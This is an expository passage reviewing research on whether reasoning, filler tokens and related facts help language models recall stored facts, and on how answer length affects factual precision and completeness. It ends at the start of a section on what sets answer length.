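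*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) has a similar result for networks that calculate with low precision. With T written steps, such a network can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. In the paper's experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks like the cups, especially for networks with few layers.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They also concern problems in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, and recalling someone's birth year is not obviously such a problem.

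In *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025) study something closer to recall. They ask how many parameters a transformer needs to answer all N questions on a list correctly when the answers need not follow any pattern. Ignoring smaller factors, the number is proportional to N with or without a chain of thought. So writing before answering does not let a model store more facts, which fits the capacity limits researchers have measured with invented biographies.

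The theory therefore gives no reason why a model should need to write anything before stating a single stored fact. But it doesn't rule out that training leaves some facts in a form that one pass often fails to retrieve, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

### Questions that need two facts

The case for writing before answering is clearest when an answer depends on two facts. To answer "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" in one pass, a model has to retrieve the name Steven Spielberg and then use its remaining layers to find his birth year, 1946. If it retrieves the name too late, the layers that could have supplied the year have already run. If the model writes "Steven Spielberg" first, it then only has to recall when he was born.

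Some direct evidence supports this explanation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which the network retrieved the intermediate name but its higher layers often failed to use it. Biran and colleagues (2024) copied activations from late layers back into earlier ones, which gave the network another chance to use the name. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026).

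In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) measured how well recent open models answer questions without writing out their reasoning first. They took facts from Wikidata, such as who directed a film or founded a company, and linked them into chains of one to six, with 200 chains of each length. They turned reasoning off and tested each model only on chains where it could state every fact when asked separately. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37% to 64% of the two-fact questions, and at most 12% of questions with four or more facts. When the prompt stated the facts instead, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, the same models answered all the two-fact questions and at least 94% of the three-fact ones. These models can therefore link two or three facts without writing, but often fail when they have to recall the facts from their weights.

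Smaller models can do poorly on two-step questions even when the prompt contains the facts. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), a later paper in the series that includes the biography experiments, reports tests of models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on what it calls arguably the simplest two-step question. The prompt gave three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. The best models answered correctly about half the time, compared with a third for guessing.

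Some correct answers to two-step questions also come from shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" might answer correctly without knowing either fact. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two names that aren't neighbours in the chain. This helps, but non-neighbouring names in the remaining chains could still occur together in ordinary text, so the figures of 37% to 64% may be slightly too high.

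Testing models on invented facts avoids the problem. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned invented facts through further training. They could combine an invented fact with a real one but failed to combine two invented facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained transformers on an artificial set of facts. A standard transformer answered almost none of the two-step questions whose intermediate name had not appeared in any two-step training example. They then built Baton, a network that runs twice and passes the intermediate name to the second run in the form a written token would have at the bottom layer. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When Baton was trained to predict every token, as language models usually are,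 its accuracy rose and then fell, so returning the name to the bottom layer helps but isn't always enough.

Commercial models answer many more questions of this kind correctly when they write before answering. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested models on FRAMES, a question set that includes which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. GPT-5 answered 14.6% correctly with almost no reasoning and 64.9% with an average of 675 reasoning tokens. Part of this gain came from attempting more questions. GPT-5 was told to answer only if it was sure, and without reasoning it declined three quarters of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted also rose, from 58% to 81%.

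### One-fact questions with reasoning on and off

Most WikiProfile questions need only one fact, so the model has no intermediate name to write down. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps with such questions anyway. Four of the six authors also worked on *Inside-Out*. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which let the user switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

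The test had 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. The second group uses the four types of question from *Inside-Out*, such as who wrote a book. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and computed pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of the 100 answers are correct, the estimate is

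pass@k = 1 − C(100 − c, k) / C(100, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A question that the model gets right once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.01 and a pass@100 of 1.

Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning improved pass@k on factual questions at every k up to 100, in all three models and on both sets of questions. The gain often widened as k grew, and in some cases pass@k nearly doubled, as it did for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. If reasoning only helped a model give the right answer more often to questions it already sometimes got right, the gain would shrink as k grew, because many attempts without reasoning would also turn up the answer. Earlier studies of mathematics and programming usually found such a shrinking gain when they compared models before and after training to reason.

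They conclude that reasoning lets the model reach correct answers it would otherwise almost never give. A high pass@100 can also come from luck. If reasoning makes the answers more varied, a hundred attempts at a founding year will cover more of the likely years. But luck is a poor explanation for the rise in pass@1, which gives no credit for variety, and luck can't explain much on EntityQuestions, where there are too many possible answers to guess.

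To compare models, the researchers average the relative gain over all k, giving larger k more weight:

Ω = Σ k × [(pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / pass@k without] / Σ k

By this measure, weaker models gained more, partly because the same gain in percentage points produces a larger Ω when the score without reasoning is low.

The gains do not seem to come from breaking complicated questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that reasoning helped more with the questions marked as needing several steps or some reasoning. Few questions were marked this way, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

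### Replacing the reasoning with filler

Gekhman and colleagues then looked for the cause, testing only Gemini 2.5 Flash because the experiments were expensive. They replaced each reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. The accuracy of a single answer rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

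The length of the text itself made a difference. The model may also answer better in reasoning mode for other reasons, such as having been trained on more examples of that mode, so the researchers also ran it in reasoning mode with "Let me think." written only once. It did consistently worse than when the phrase was repeated. For example, when asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame admitted Mary Engle Pennington, the model answered 2019 without reasoning, gave another wrong answer after one "Let me think.", and gave the correct answer, 2018, after many. It also answered 2018 after its real reasoning trace, which did little more than restate the question and plan a web search that the model couldn't carry out.

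With its real traces, the model got 27.9% and 56.9% of single answers right on nearly the same two sets of questions, so filler produced most of the gain for a single answer. No length of filler that the researchers tried matched real reasoning over the full range of k. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. This decline doesn't necessarily mean that extra computation is harmful, because thousands of repeated sentences are very different from the model's usual input, and very long inputs can themselves lower performance.

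Gekhman and colleagues suggest that filler tokens let a model get past the depth limit of a single pass. But repeated filler carries no intermediate results back to the bottom layer, so the gain more likely comes from computation done in parallel. Brauer and colleagues found signs of this in DeepSeek V3. When the model solved equations with dots before the answer, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as without the dots, but were spread over more positions. This pattern looked more like an ordinary single pass than like written reasoning.

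Early tests of filler found no benefit. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and mathematics tests with filler than when they answered directly. Researchers later trained models to use it. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes how Goyal and colleagues (2024) improved a model's reasoning by adding special pause tokens to give it time before answering. More recent models benefit without special training. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), filler raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests by up to 12.4 percentage points, though larger models gained less. The results depended on the kind of filler, and most of the models did much worse with more than 64 padding tokens, which normally only fill out a text to a set length.

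Brauer and colleagues tested filler on questions that require recalling a fact and doing a short calculation, such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. DeepSeek V3 answered 54% correctly without filler and about 72% with 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters before the answer. When a question required adding two recalled numbers, filler raised accuracy from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3 and from 27% to 36% for Kimi K2. Filler placed before the question had no effect, presumably because the model could not start the calculation yet.

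The researchers also translated the activations at the filler positions into the tokens they most resembled. For the sums of two recalled numbers, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the answer was wrong, both numbers were usually still there, but their sum was missing. The activations also affected the answer. When the researchers copied them from one question into another, the first question's answer rose from around 96th to around 11th among the candidates for the second, and the model gave it outright in 13% of cases. These experiments are good evidence that models compute something useful while they process filler, but weaker evidence that filler helps recall, because in the wrong sums the model had often recalled the facts and failed to add them.

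*Think Fast* (2026) reports practically no overall effect of filler on leading models with reasoning off, across a range of tests, although repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus models somewhat. A model can attend only to earlier text, so it reads the opening words of a question before it has seen the rest. Unlike filler dots, a second copy lets the model interpret those words in light of the whole question.

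The age of the models can explain the early failures but not the result in *Think Fast*. The kind of task probably matters too. Brauer and colleagues saw gains of 3 to 30 points in DeepSeek V3 depending on the task, so an average over many tests could hide a benefit for factual questions. *Think Fast* includes tests unrelated to factual recall, such as the Sally-Anne test of whether someone understands another person's false belief. The position of the filler may also matter. Gekhman and colleagues put it where Gemini 2.5 Flash normally writes its reasoning. The model may have learned in training to use that space, and the same text might have helped less elsewhere. This can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 benefited without the usual training for reasoning.

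### Related facts as a route to the answer

The reasoning traces for one-fact questions consisted mostly of possible answers, descriptions of searches and facts related to the question, with few logical steps. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that these related facts make the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming. They compare it to a theory of human memory in which thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve.

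To test this, they had a language model extract the facts from each trace. They removed facts already in the question and any statement that revealed either the correct answer or the one the model had chosen. They then gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either in the prompt with reasoning off or, with reasoning on, in place of the trace. For comparison, they ran both versions with meaningless text of similar length.

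Facts did considerably better than meaningless text in both versions. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with facts worked as well as full reasoning and used far fewer tokens, so most of the original trace seems to have been unnecessary there.

The paper's example is the question of who was the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed all ten kings and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then gave the model this list with reasoning off, minus the statement that he was the tenth, and it again answered correctly. When they replaced the list with meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

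The filter kept statements that mentioned the right name without linking it to the question, so some lists still contained the answer and could reveal it. Gekhman and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still considerably more than meaningless text, so mentions of the answer can explain only part of the effect.

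A trace may contain well-chosen facts because the model has already half recalled the answer. Someone who has Birendra in mind will list the Shah kings, and the list will point to him even with his name removed. The experiment shows that related facts help once they are on the page, but not that the model would have found them without some memory of the answer to guide it. Partial recall could guide the choice of facts and the facts could still help, because a weak association might be enough to produce the right list but not the right name.

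### When the intermediate facts are false

If facts in the trace help a model recall the answer, false ones might lead it astray. Gekhman and colleagues checked every fact in every trace with a version of Gemini that could search the web. They discarded traces whose facts they couldn't verify and compared the rest:

| Facts in the trace | Correct answers, SimpleQA-Verified | Correct answers, EntityQuestions |
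| --- | --- | --- |
| All true | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Much of this gap could come from the questions themselves. A model that knows little about an obscure novelist will probably invent facts about her and get her husband's name wrong, without one mistake causing the other. The researchers therefore compared traces within each question, using only questions with at least ten traces of each kind. For each question, they plotted the success rate after false facts against the rate after true ones. A line through the points had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, and they interpreted a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts reduce accuracy.

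That is weak evidence, because a success rate based on ten traces is imprecise, and random error of this kind flattens the line even if false facts do no harm. The average difference within questions would be a more direct measure. It is still plausible that false facts do some harm, since true ones help and the model cannot check what it has written against an outside source.

Gekhman and colleagues also simulated having the model answer only from traces that contained facts, all of them true. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Selecting traces this way wouldn't be much use when answering a question, because anyone who can check the facts with a search engine could look up the answer instead. The researchers propose using such checks in training, to reward models for writing true facts as they reason.

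### Training models to reason for recall

Developers mostly train models to reason on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the results. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) asked whether this training also teaches models to reason well when recalling facts. They tested four models on TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions) and Natural Questions (a set of questions people had typed into Google). Turning reasoning off in three of the models lowered scores by 6.9 points on average. Adding "think step-by-step" to the normal prompt raised scores in all four, by only 0.8 points on average.

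Ma and Hewitt take the small gain as a sign that the models don't reason about facts as well as they could, because the same words didn't improve their mathematics. But only three of the models showed no gain in mathematics. GPT-5.2, by far the strongest, gained 1.2 points on mathematics, more than on either set of factual questions.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, write several reasoning traces and answers for each TriviaQA training question. They rewarded correct answers and didn't grade the reasoning. On new TriviaQA questions, the model's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. When they instead trained it to imitate its own successful traces, accuracy reached only 63.8%.

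Accuracy also rose on questions from other sources, by 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one fact. On SimpleQA it went from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be chance. (These figures allow for differences in the form of the answer. Under exact matching, the TriviaQA score rose by 27 points, much of which must come from learning to give the answer in the expected form.)

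The average reasoning trace grew only from 94 tokens to 107, and where training had corrected an answer, the model often wrote the right answer sooner instead of reasoning in more steps. Ma and Hewitt couldn't say what had improved in the traces. Perhaps training made the right answers more likely from the start, and the reasoning had little to do with it. Either way, the model recalled more of what it already stored with little extra writing, so writing more is not the only way to improve recall.

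### Does more reasoning help?

Zhao and colleagues argue that more reasoning does not reliably help models answer factual questions. They tested 14 models without search on SimpleQA, FRAMES and FACTS Parametric, a set based on what people commonly ask. They varied the length of the reasoning through the models' own settings or, for some open models, by adding "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped reasoning.

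For most models, longer reasoning brought little or no gain in accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost the same results. Wrong answers often became more common. As GPT-5 mini's traces grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by over 15 percentage points. The share rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lowest setting. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b guessed that an honour might date from 2005, made up supporting details and ended almost certain of a wrong answer.

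Longer reasoning thus made many models more willing to answer without making them better informed. Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 instead declined more questions when they reasoned longer, which was the main reason they made fewer errors.

Zhao and colleagues also report that wrong answers appear proportionally earlier in longer traces, on average 17% of the way through on SimpleQA at high effort and 46% at low effort. They take this as a sign that the model commits early and then looks for support. But the high-effort traces were over eight times longer, so the wrong answer probably came after more tokens than at low effort.

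They support their findings with a theorem about mutual information, which measures how many bits one thing reveals about another. If A is the true answer and R is the model's response, then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; model)

so a response can't reveal more about the answer than the trained model contains. They derive a minimum error rate from this. If the answer is one of 500 equally likely years and the model holds no information about it, the model must be wrong at least 89% of the time, however long it reasons.

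The theorem is correct, and it doesn't conflict with the evidence that reasoning helps recall. When the weights contain the fact, the limit allows a correct answer every time. Zhao and colleagues say this, and distinguish a model that lacks the information from one that has it but needs more computation to use it.

An appendix to their paper compares reasoning with little or none, which is closer to what Gekhman and colleagues did. These are the results for SimpleQA:

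| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Correct, without → with reasoning (%) | Wrong, without → with reasoning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 477 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 296 | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 534 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 618 | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 |

A few hundred tokens of reasoning doubled GPT-5's score, but multiplying the length of its traces after that added little. Most of the apparent disagreement arises because the researchers compared different things. Gekhman and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, while Zhao and colleagues mainly compared a lot with a little. For most of these models, some reasoning is better than none, but adding a lot more doesn't help. Gemini 2.5 is a partial exception. It gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when its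 reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the lower limit often cut its reasoning short, but it gained nothing more at 2,048.

How much reasoning helps also depends on what a model has stored. Qwen3-8B got no more answers right with reasoning, perhaps because it had never stored most of these facts. That explanation fits WikiProfile, in which reasoning recovered many facts that a model had encoded but few that it had not. It doesn't fit the claim that weaker models benefit most, unless "weaker" means a model like Qwen3-32B, which is large enough to have stored many facts but poor at recalling them without reasoning first.

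No one has yet tested how the length of reasoning affects accuracy using only facts that a model is known to have encoded. If accuracy on those facts also levelled off after a few hundred tokens, further reasoning would be a poor way to recall the rest. If accuracy kept rising, the flat results on SimpleQA would be mostly due to facts that the models never stored.

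## The view that longer answers add errors and still leave facts out

A longer final answer is riskier than a longer reasoning trace, which the user can skip, because the reader sees every added claim and may rely on it. One argument against longer answers is that a model states the facts it is surest of first, so each further paragraph draws on facts it has learned less well. Models also get some facts right when asked about them individually but wrong when they have to state several at once. And they leave out facts that would take only a few words, even when the prompt asks for everything they recall. If all this is true, asking for a longer answer is a poor way to get more of what a model knows.

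### How researchers grade long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole says little. Graders instead split the answer into claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check them one by one. Two scores matter here:

factual precision = true claims in the answer / all claims in the answer

completeness = correct items the answer includes / all correct items

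A biography with 20 claims, 18 of them true, has a precision of 90%. If a reference list has 60 facts about the person and the biography includes 15 of them, its completeness is 25%. Precision is easier to measure because it needs no reference list, but used alone it favors very short answers, since an answer with a single claim scores 100% if that claim is true. *VeriFact* (2025) and *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore grade long answers on both measures.

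Programs now do most of the checking. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares each claim with a single Wikipedia page, so it can reject true claims that are missing from that page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, a fact given on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. SAFE, by Wei and colleagues (2024), uses Google searches instead and takes about 28 minutes per answer.

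*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in a program called BAFE. Three of the paper's four authors also wrote the study of reasoning length and factual accuracy. BAFE first checks a claim against a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to make sense on its own, runs one Google search and checks the claim against the results. It counts the claim as an error if neither source supports it. On 786 claims from biographies, BAFE agreed with the majority of three human graders 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for SAFE and 70.0% for FActScore.

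### What the added words contain

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether longer answers contain proportionally more errors. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, some famous and some obscure, and changed only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. In a second task, GPT-4o described 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, and precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

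These figures are averages over whole answers. To decide whether a longer answer is worth having, one needs the precision of the added part. Suppose that the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and that the first part of a longer answer is as accurate as a short answer. Then for the biographies:

second hundred words: 2 × 92.2 − 94.5 = 89.9%

next three hundred words: (5 × 90.5 − 2 × 92.2) / 3 = 89.4%

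In the second task, the same calculation gives 96.6% for the 400 words after the first hundred.

So an added claim in a biography is nearly twice as likely to be wrong as one in the first hundred words, but about nine in ten added claims are still true. If 100 words hold 20 claims, the 100-word biography has about 19 true claims and one false one, while the 500-word biography has about 90 true claims and 10 false ones. This considerably weakens the argument against longer answers, because someone who wants more of what GPT-4o has learned about a person can get it by asking for 500 words. The argument is stronger for readers who can't check the claims, since they can't tell which ten are false.

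The number of claims may not grow in proportion to the number of words. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports that models with research tools usually wrote far more than the experts' average of 536 words, and that the extra text was mostly headings, background and explanations that the question didn't call for. If GPT-4o also pads its longer biographies, they contain fewer added claims than proportional growth would give, and those claims must be less accurate to lower the average accuracy by the same amount. But moderate padding makes little difference. If the 500-word biography has only three times as many claims as the 100-word one, 88.5% of the added claims are true.

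Grading could have the opposite effect, because BAFE counts a claim as false when it finds no support for it. Obscure details are harder to find on a Wikipedia page or in search results, and longer biographies presumably contain more of them. BAFE's verdicts differ from human graders' on about one claim in nine, so even a small bias against obscure details could account for part of a four-point fall. The experiments cover only one model, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

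### Why precision falls

Zhao and colleagues used biographies to test three possible causes. The first was error propagation, in which one mistake leads to others. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) had reported that an earlier mistake could lead ChatGPT and GPT-4 to misstate simple facts that they would otherwise have got right.

To look for this, the researchers marked each claim in a biography as supported or unsupported and calculated how well an error predicted another error one to eight claims later. The correlation was about 0.1 for the next claim and close to zero after that. They then planted errors. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date in the opening sentence from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. These were the average results:

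| Part of the biography | Precision, original opening | Precision, altered opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted errors did not lead to further errors. But a wrong birth date is a mild test, because little else in a biography depends on it. A wrong profession might cause more errors.

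The second possible cause was long context. As an answer grows, the model has more earlier text to take into account, which might make it less accurate. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write a section of 100 to 500 words on a person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on the person's career, and graded only the career section. A few hundred words of earlier text evidently made no difference to its precision, which went from 92.5% to 92.3% as the early-life section grew and from 92.5% to 92.8% as the personal-life section grew.

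That left what the researchers call facts exhaustion, in which the model uses up its reliable facts and turns to less reliable ones. They compared 400-word answers on one topic with answers of the same length divided equally between two. Dividing the answer raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points for every pair of topics. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%.

This experiment is the strongest evidence against longer answers. If the first 200 words on early life or personal life are 85.4% accurate, the second 200 are about 79.6% accurate, so about one in five of the added claims is false. Lengthening an answer on a narrow topic is much riskier than lengthening a general biography.

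Zhao and colleagues conclude that exhaustion is the main cause of the fall in precision. Exhaustion fits their results better than the other two explanations, but the general biographies don't show a supply of facts steadily running out. Precision drops sharply after the first sentence, which typically gives a name, a profession and a birth date. By the calculation above, it then stays near 90% from the second hundred words to the end. Average precision keeps falling mainly because the more accurate opening makes up a shrinking share of the text.

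The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-4o had no other reliable facts stored. The researchers acknowledge that they could not examine its stored knowledge directly. In WikiProfile, models often failed to recall facts that they had encoded, and the same may happen in a long biography. The model could run out of facts it recalls easily and fill the remaining space with guesses, even though its weights still hold other facts.

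### Facts that models recall only when asked separately

Models do lose some facts when they have to state several together. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) put 3,000 factual questions to 16 open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. They asked each question on its own and then as part of a longer question covering five facts about the same topic. Almost every model was more accurate on the separate questions. Depending on the model, 22% to 27% of the facts were correct in only one of the two forms, mostly in answers to the separate questions.

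In the five-part answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Position may not fully explain the drop. Another language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and if it tended to ask for the best-known fact first, the later ones would have been harder in any position.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that errors tended to follow one another. After three wrong answers in a row, the chance that the next would be right fell from 45% to 24%. They take this as a sign that errors cause more errors, which seems to conflict with the GPT-4o experiments. But ignorance of the topic could explain both the earlier and the later mistakes, as with false facts in reasoning traces. Half the topics came from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages and half from the most viewed, so the models probably knew some far better than others. The correlations in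 the GPT-4o study largely avoid this problem because they measure errors against each biography's own average. The planted errors are even more direct evidence, although smaller models may be easier to mislead than GPT-4o.

### Omissions in short answers

Precision doesn't show what an answer leaves out. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested for omissions with 1,094 questions that have more than one documented answer. To find these questions, they looked for disagreements about the same fact among web pages that a standard quality filter for training data would remove. They kept a question only if independent sources supported each answer and human reviewers approved the question. One question is about Mother Teresa's birth date, which some sources give as August 26, 1910 and others as August 27.

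The 32 models had no access to search. The prompt told them to state every value they recalled if reputable sources differed, and to use at most three sentences. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | All documented answers | Only some of them | None, or a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 52.4 | 45.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4 | 47.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
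| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2 | 50.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.9 | 58.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7 | 17.0 | 81.4 |

The three strongest models gave at least one documented answer to over 97% of the questions, but gave every documented answer to only about half. Lack of room can't explain these omissions, because a second date fits easily into three sentences and the models could use up to 32,768 tokens of output. But the results don't show whether longer answers would have included more, because Pan and colleagues didn't ask for them.

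The models may have left facts out because they never stored them or because they failed to recall them. Models gave complete answers more often when more pages in the researchers' web corpus supported the rarer answer, which fits both explanations. Turning on reasoning raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 for GPT-OSS-120B, which suggests that recall is at least part of the problem. Among the Qwen3.5 models, those with 9 billion parameters or more gained 0.7 to 4.4 points, while the two smallest lost 0.6 and 0.4. Those losses were only seven and four questions, so they could be chance, but one case shows how reasoning might hurt. Without reasoning, the 2-billion-parameter model gave Frederick Douglass's birth year as 1818 and mentioned that some sources say 1817. With reasoning, it gave only 1818 and claimed that the records consistently confirmed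 it.

A model might also leave out an answer because it treats it as a mistake. Many models said that August 27 was the date of Mother Teresa's baptism, not her birth. Another question asks how many New Zealand MPs voted for a marriage bill at its first reading, and accepts both 78, an early report, and 80, the corrected count. None of the 32 models gave both. A model that gives only 80 is arguably right to do so, especially as the prompt asked about disagreements between reputable sources. So the models probably leave out less of what they have learned than these scores suggest.

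### Measuring completeness in lists

Questions with a list of correct answers avoid this difficulty, because every item belongs in the answer. The problem is matching the items. In *LongRecall*, Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025) define completeness as

completeness = (1 / |F|) × Σ c(f)

where F is the set of reference facts, |F| is their number, and c(f) is 1 if one or more claims in the answer establish fact f, and 0 if they don't.

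Their method, also called LongRecall, first splits the reference text and the answer into facts that make sense on their own. For each reference fact, it looks for claims with similar wording and uses a language model to check whether any of them states the fact. If none does, the method looks for claims with similar meaning and repeats the check. It can therefore recognize the director Federico Fellini in an answer that calls him "Il Maestro", which a search for his name would miss. The method also avoids counting a mention of "Bergman Jr." as Ingmar Bergman.

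On list questions from the QAMPARI dataset, LongRecall's matches had an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.78 for searching for exact names. The same language model scored only 0.52 when given both complete lists and asked to match them, partly because it often matched reference facts to themselves.

GPT-4o's answers to 500 of these questions left out most of the reference facts. None of the methods found a match for 3,314 of the 5,687 facts, or 58%. Only the unreliable whole-list comparison found a match for another 1,210, so the true share missing is probably closer to 80%. The questions have about 11 reference facts each, and 11 names fit in a short paragraph, so lack of room is again an unlikely reason for the omissions. But Ardestani and colleagues were testing the grading method and didn't check which facts GPT-4o had stored. They also didn't vary the length of the answers, so their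 results don't show whether GPT-4o would have listed more if asked to continue.

### When models are told to be brief

If extra words mainly add errors, telling a model to be brief should make it more accurate. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) started with 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and reading comprehension, and picked the 115 on which small models had done better than large ones. Telling four larger models to be brief raised their accuracy on these 115 problems by 26.3 percentage points.

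The choice of problems makes this result hard to interpret. The large models had done badly on all of them, so almost any change to the prompt was likely to help. The small models, which had done well on the same problems, lost 3.1 points. Testing the instruction on all 1,485 problems would have been fairer. Most of the problems also test reasoning more than recall of obscure facts. On the reading comprehension questions, brevity didn't narrow the gap between large and small models.

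Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found in *Phare* that brevity can lower accuracy. They tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish on questions based largely on satirical news from sites such as *The Onion*. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. A model fails if it presents the joke as fact, for example by describing a secret agreement with Italy. It passes if it rejects the premise or says it knows of no such plan.

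Of the test's 876 items, 446 had prompts that asked for a short answer, with wording such as "in a few words", and the other 430 had neutral instructions or none. Three language models graded each answer by majority vote. Eleven of the 17 models tested, including GPT-4o, did significantly worse when asked to be brief, with drops of up to 20%. The other six, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, showed no significant change.

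Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave out the explanation a model needs to reject a false claim. A model could reject the French story in three words ("No such plan"), so the limit itself doesn't force a wrong answer. But a request for a few words may lead the model to name a country, because that seems to be the expected answer. It also leaves the model no room to write anything useful before committing to an answer.

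This is compatible with the biography experiments, which asked GPT-4o to recall facts about real people and always allowed it at least 100 words. *Phare* compares answers of a few words with ordinary ones and tests whether models reject invented stories. The same model can therefore be more precise in 100 words than in 500 and still be more likely to accept an invented story when it has only a few words. *Phare* also left out models with built-in reasoning, which could question the premise in a reasoning trace and still give a short answer, so it didn't test whether such reasoning would remove the harm from instructions to be brief.

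## Is answer length set by technical limits or by training?

GPT-4o had plenty of room for the items it left out of its answers to list questions. Models usually stop far below their published output limits, so something else must determine where most answers end. The best evidence points to training, in which models learn from example answers how long an answer usually is. Technical limits matter mainly when a user asks for tens of thousands of words or a developer sets a very low cap.

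### How an answer ends

A model's vocabulary includes a special end token, and the answer is over when the software picks it.

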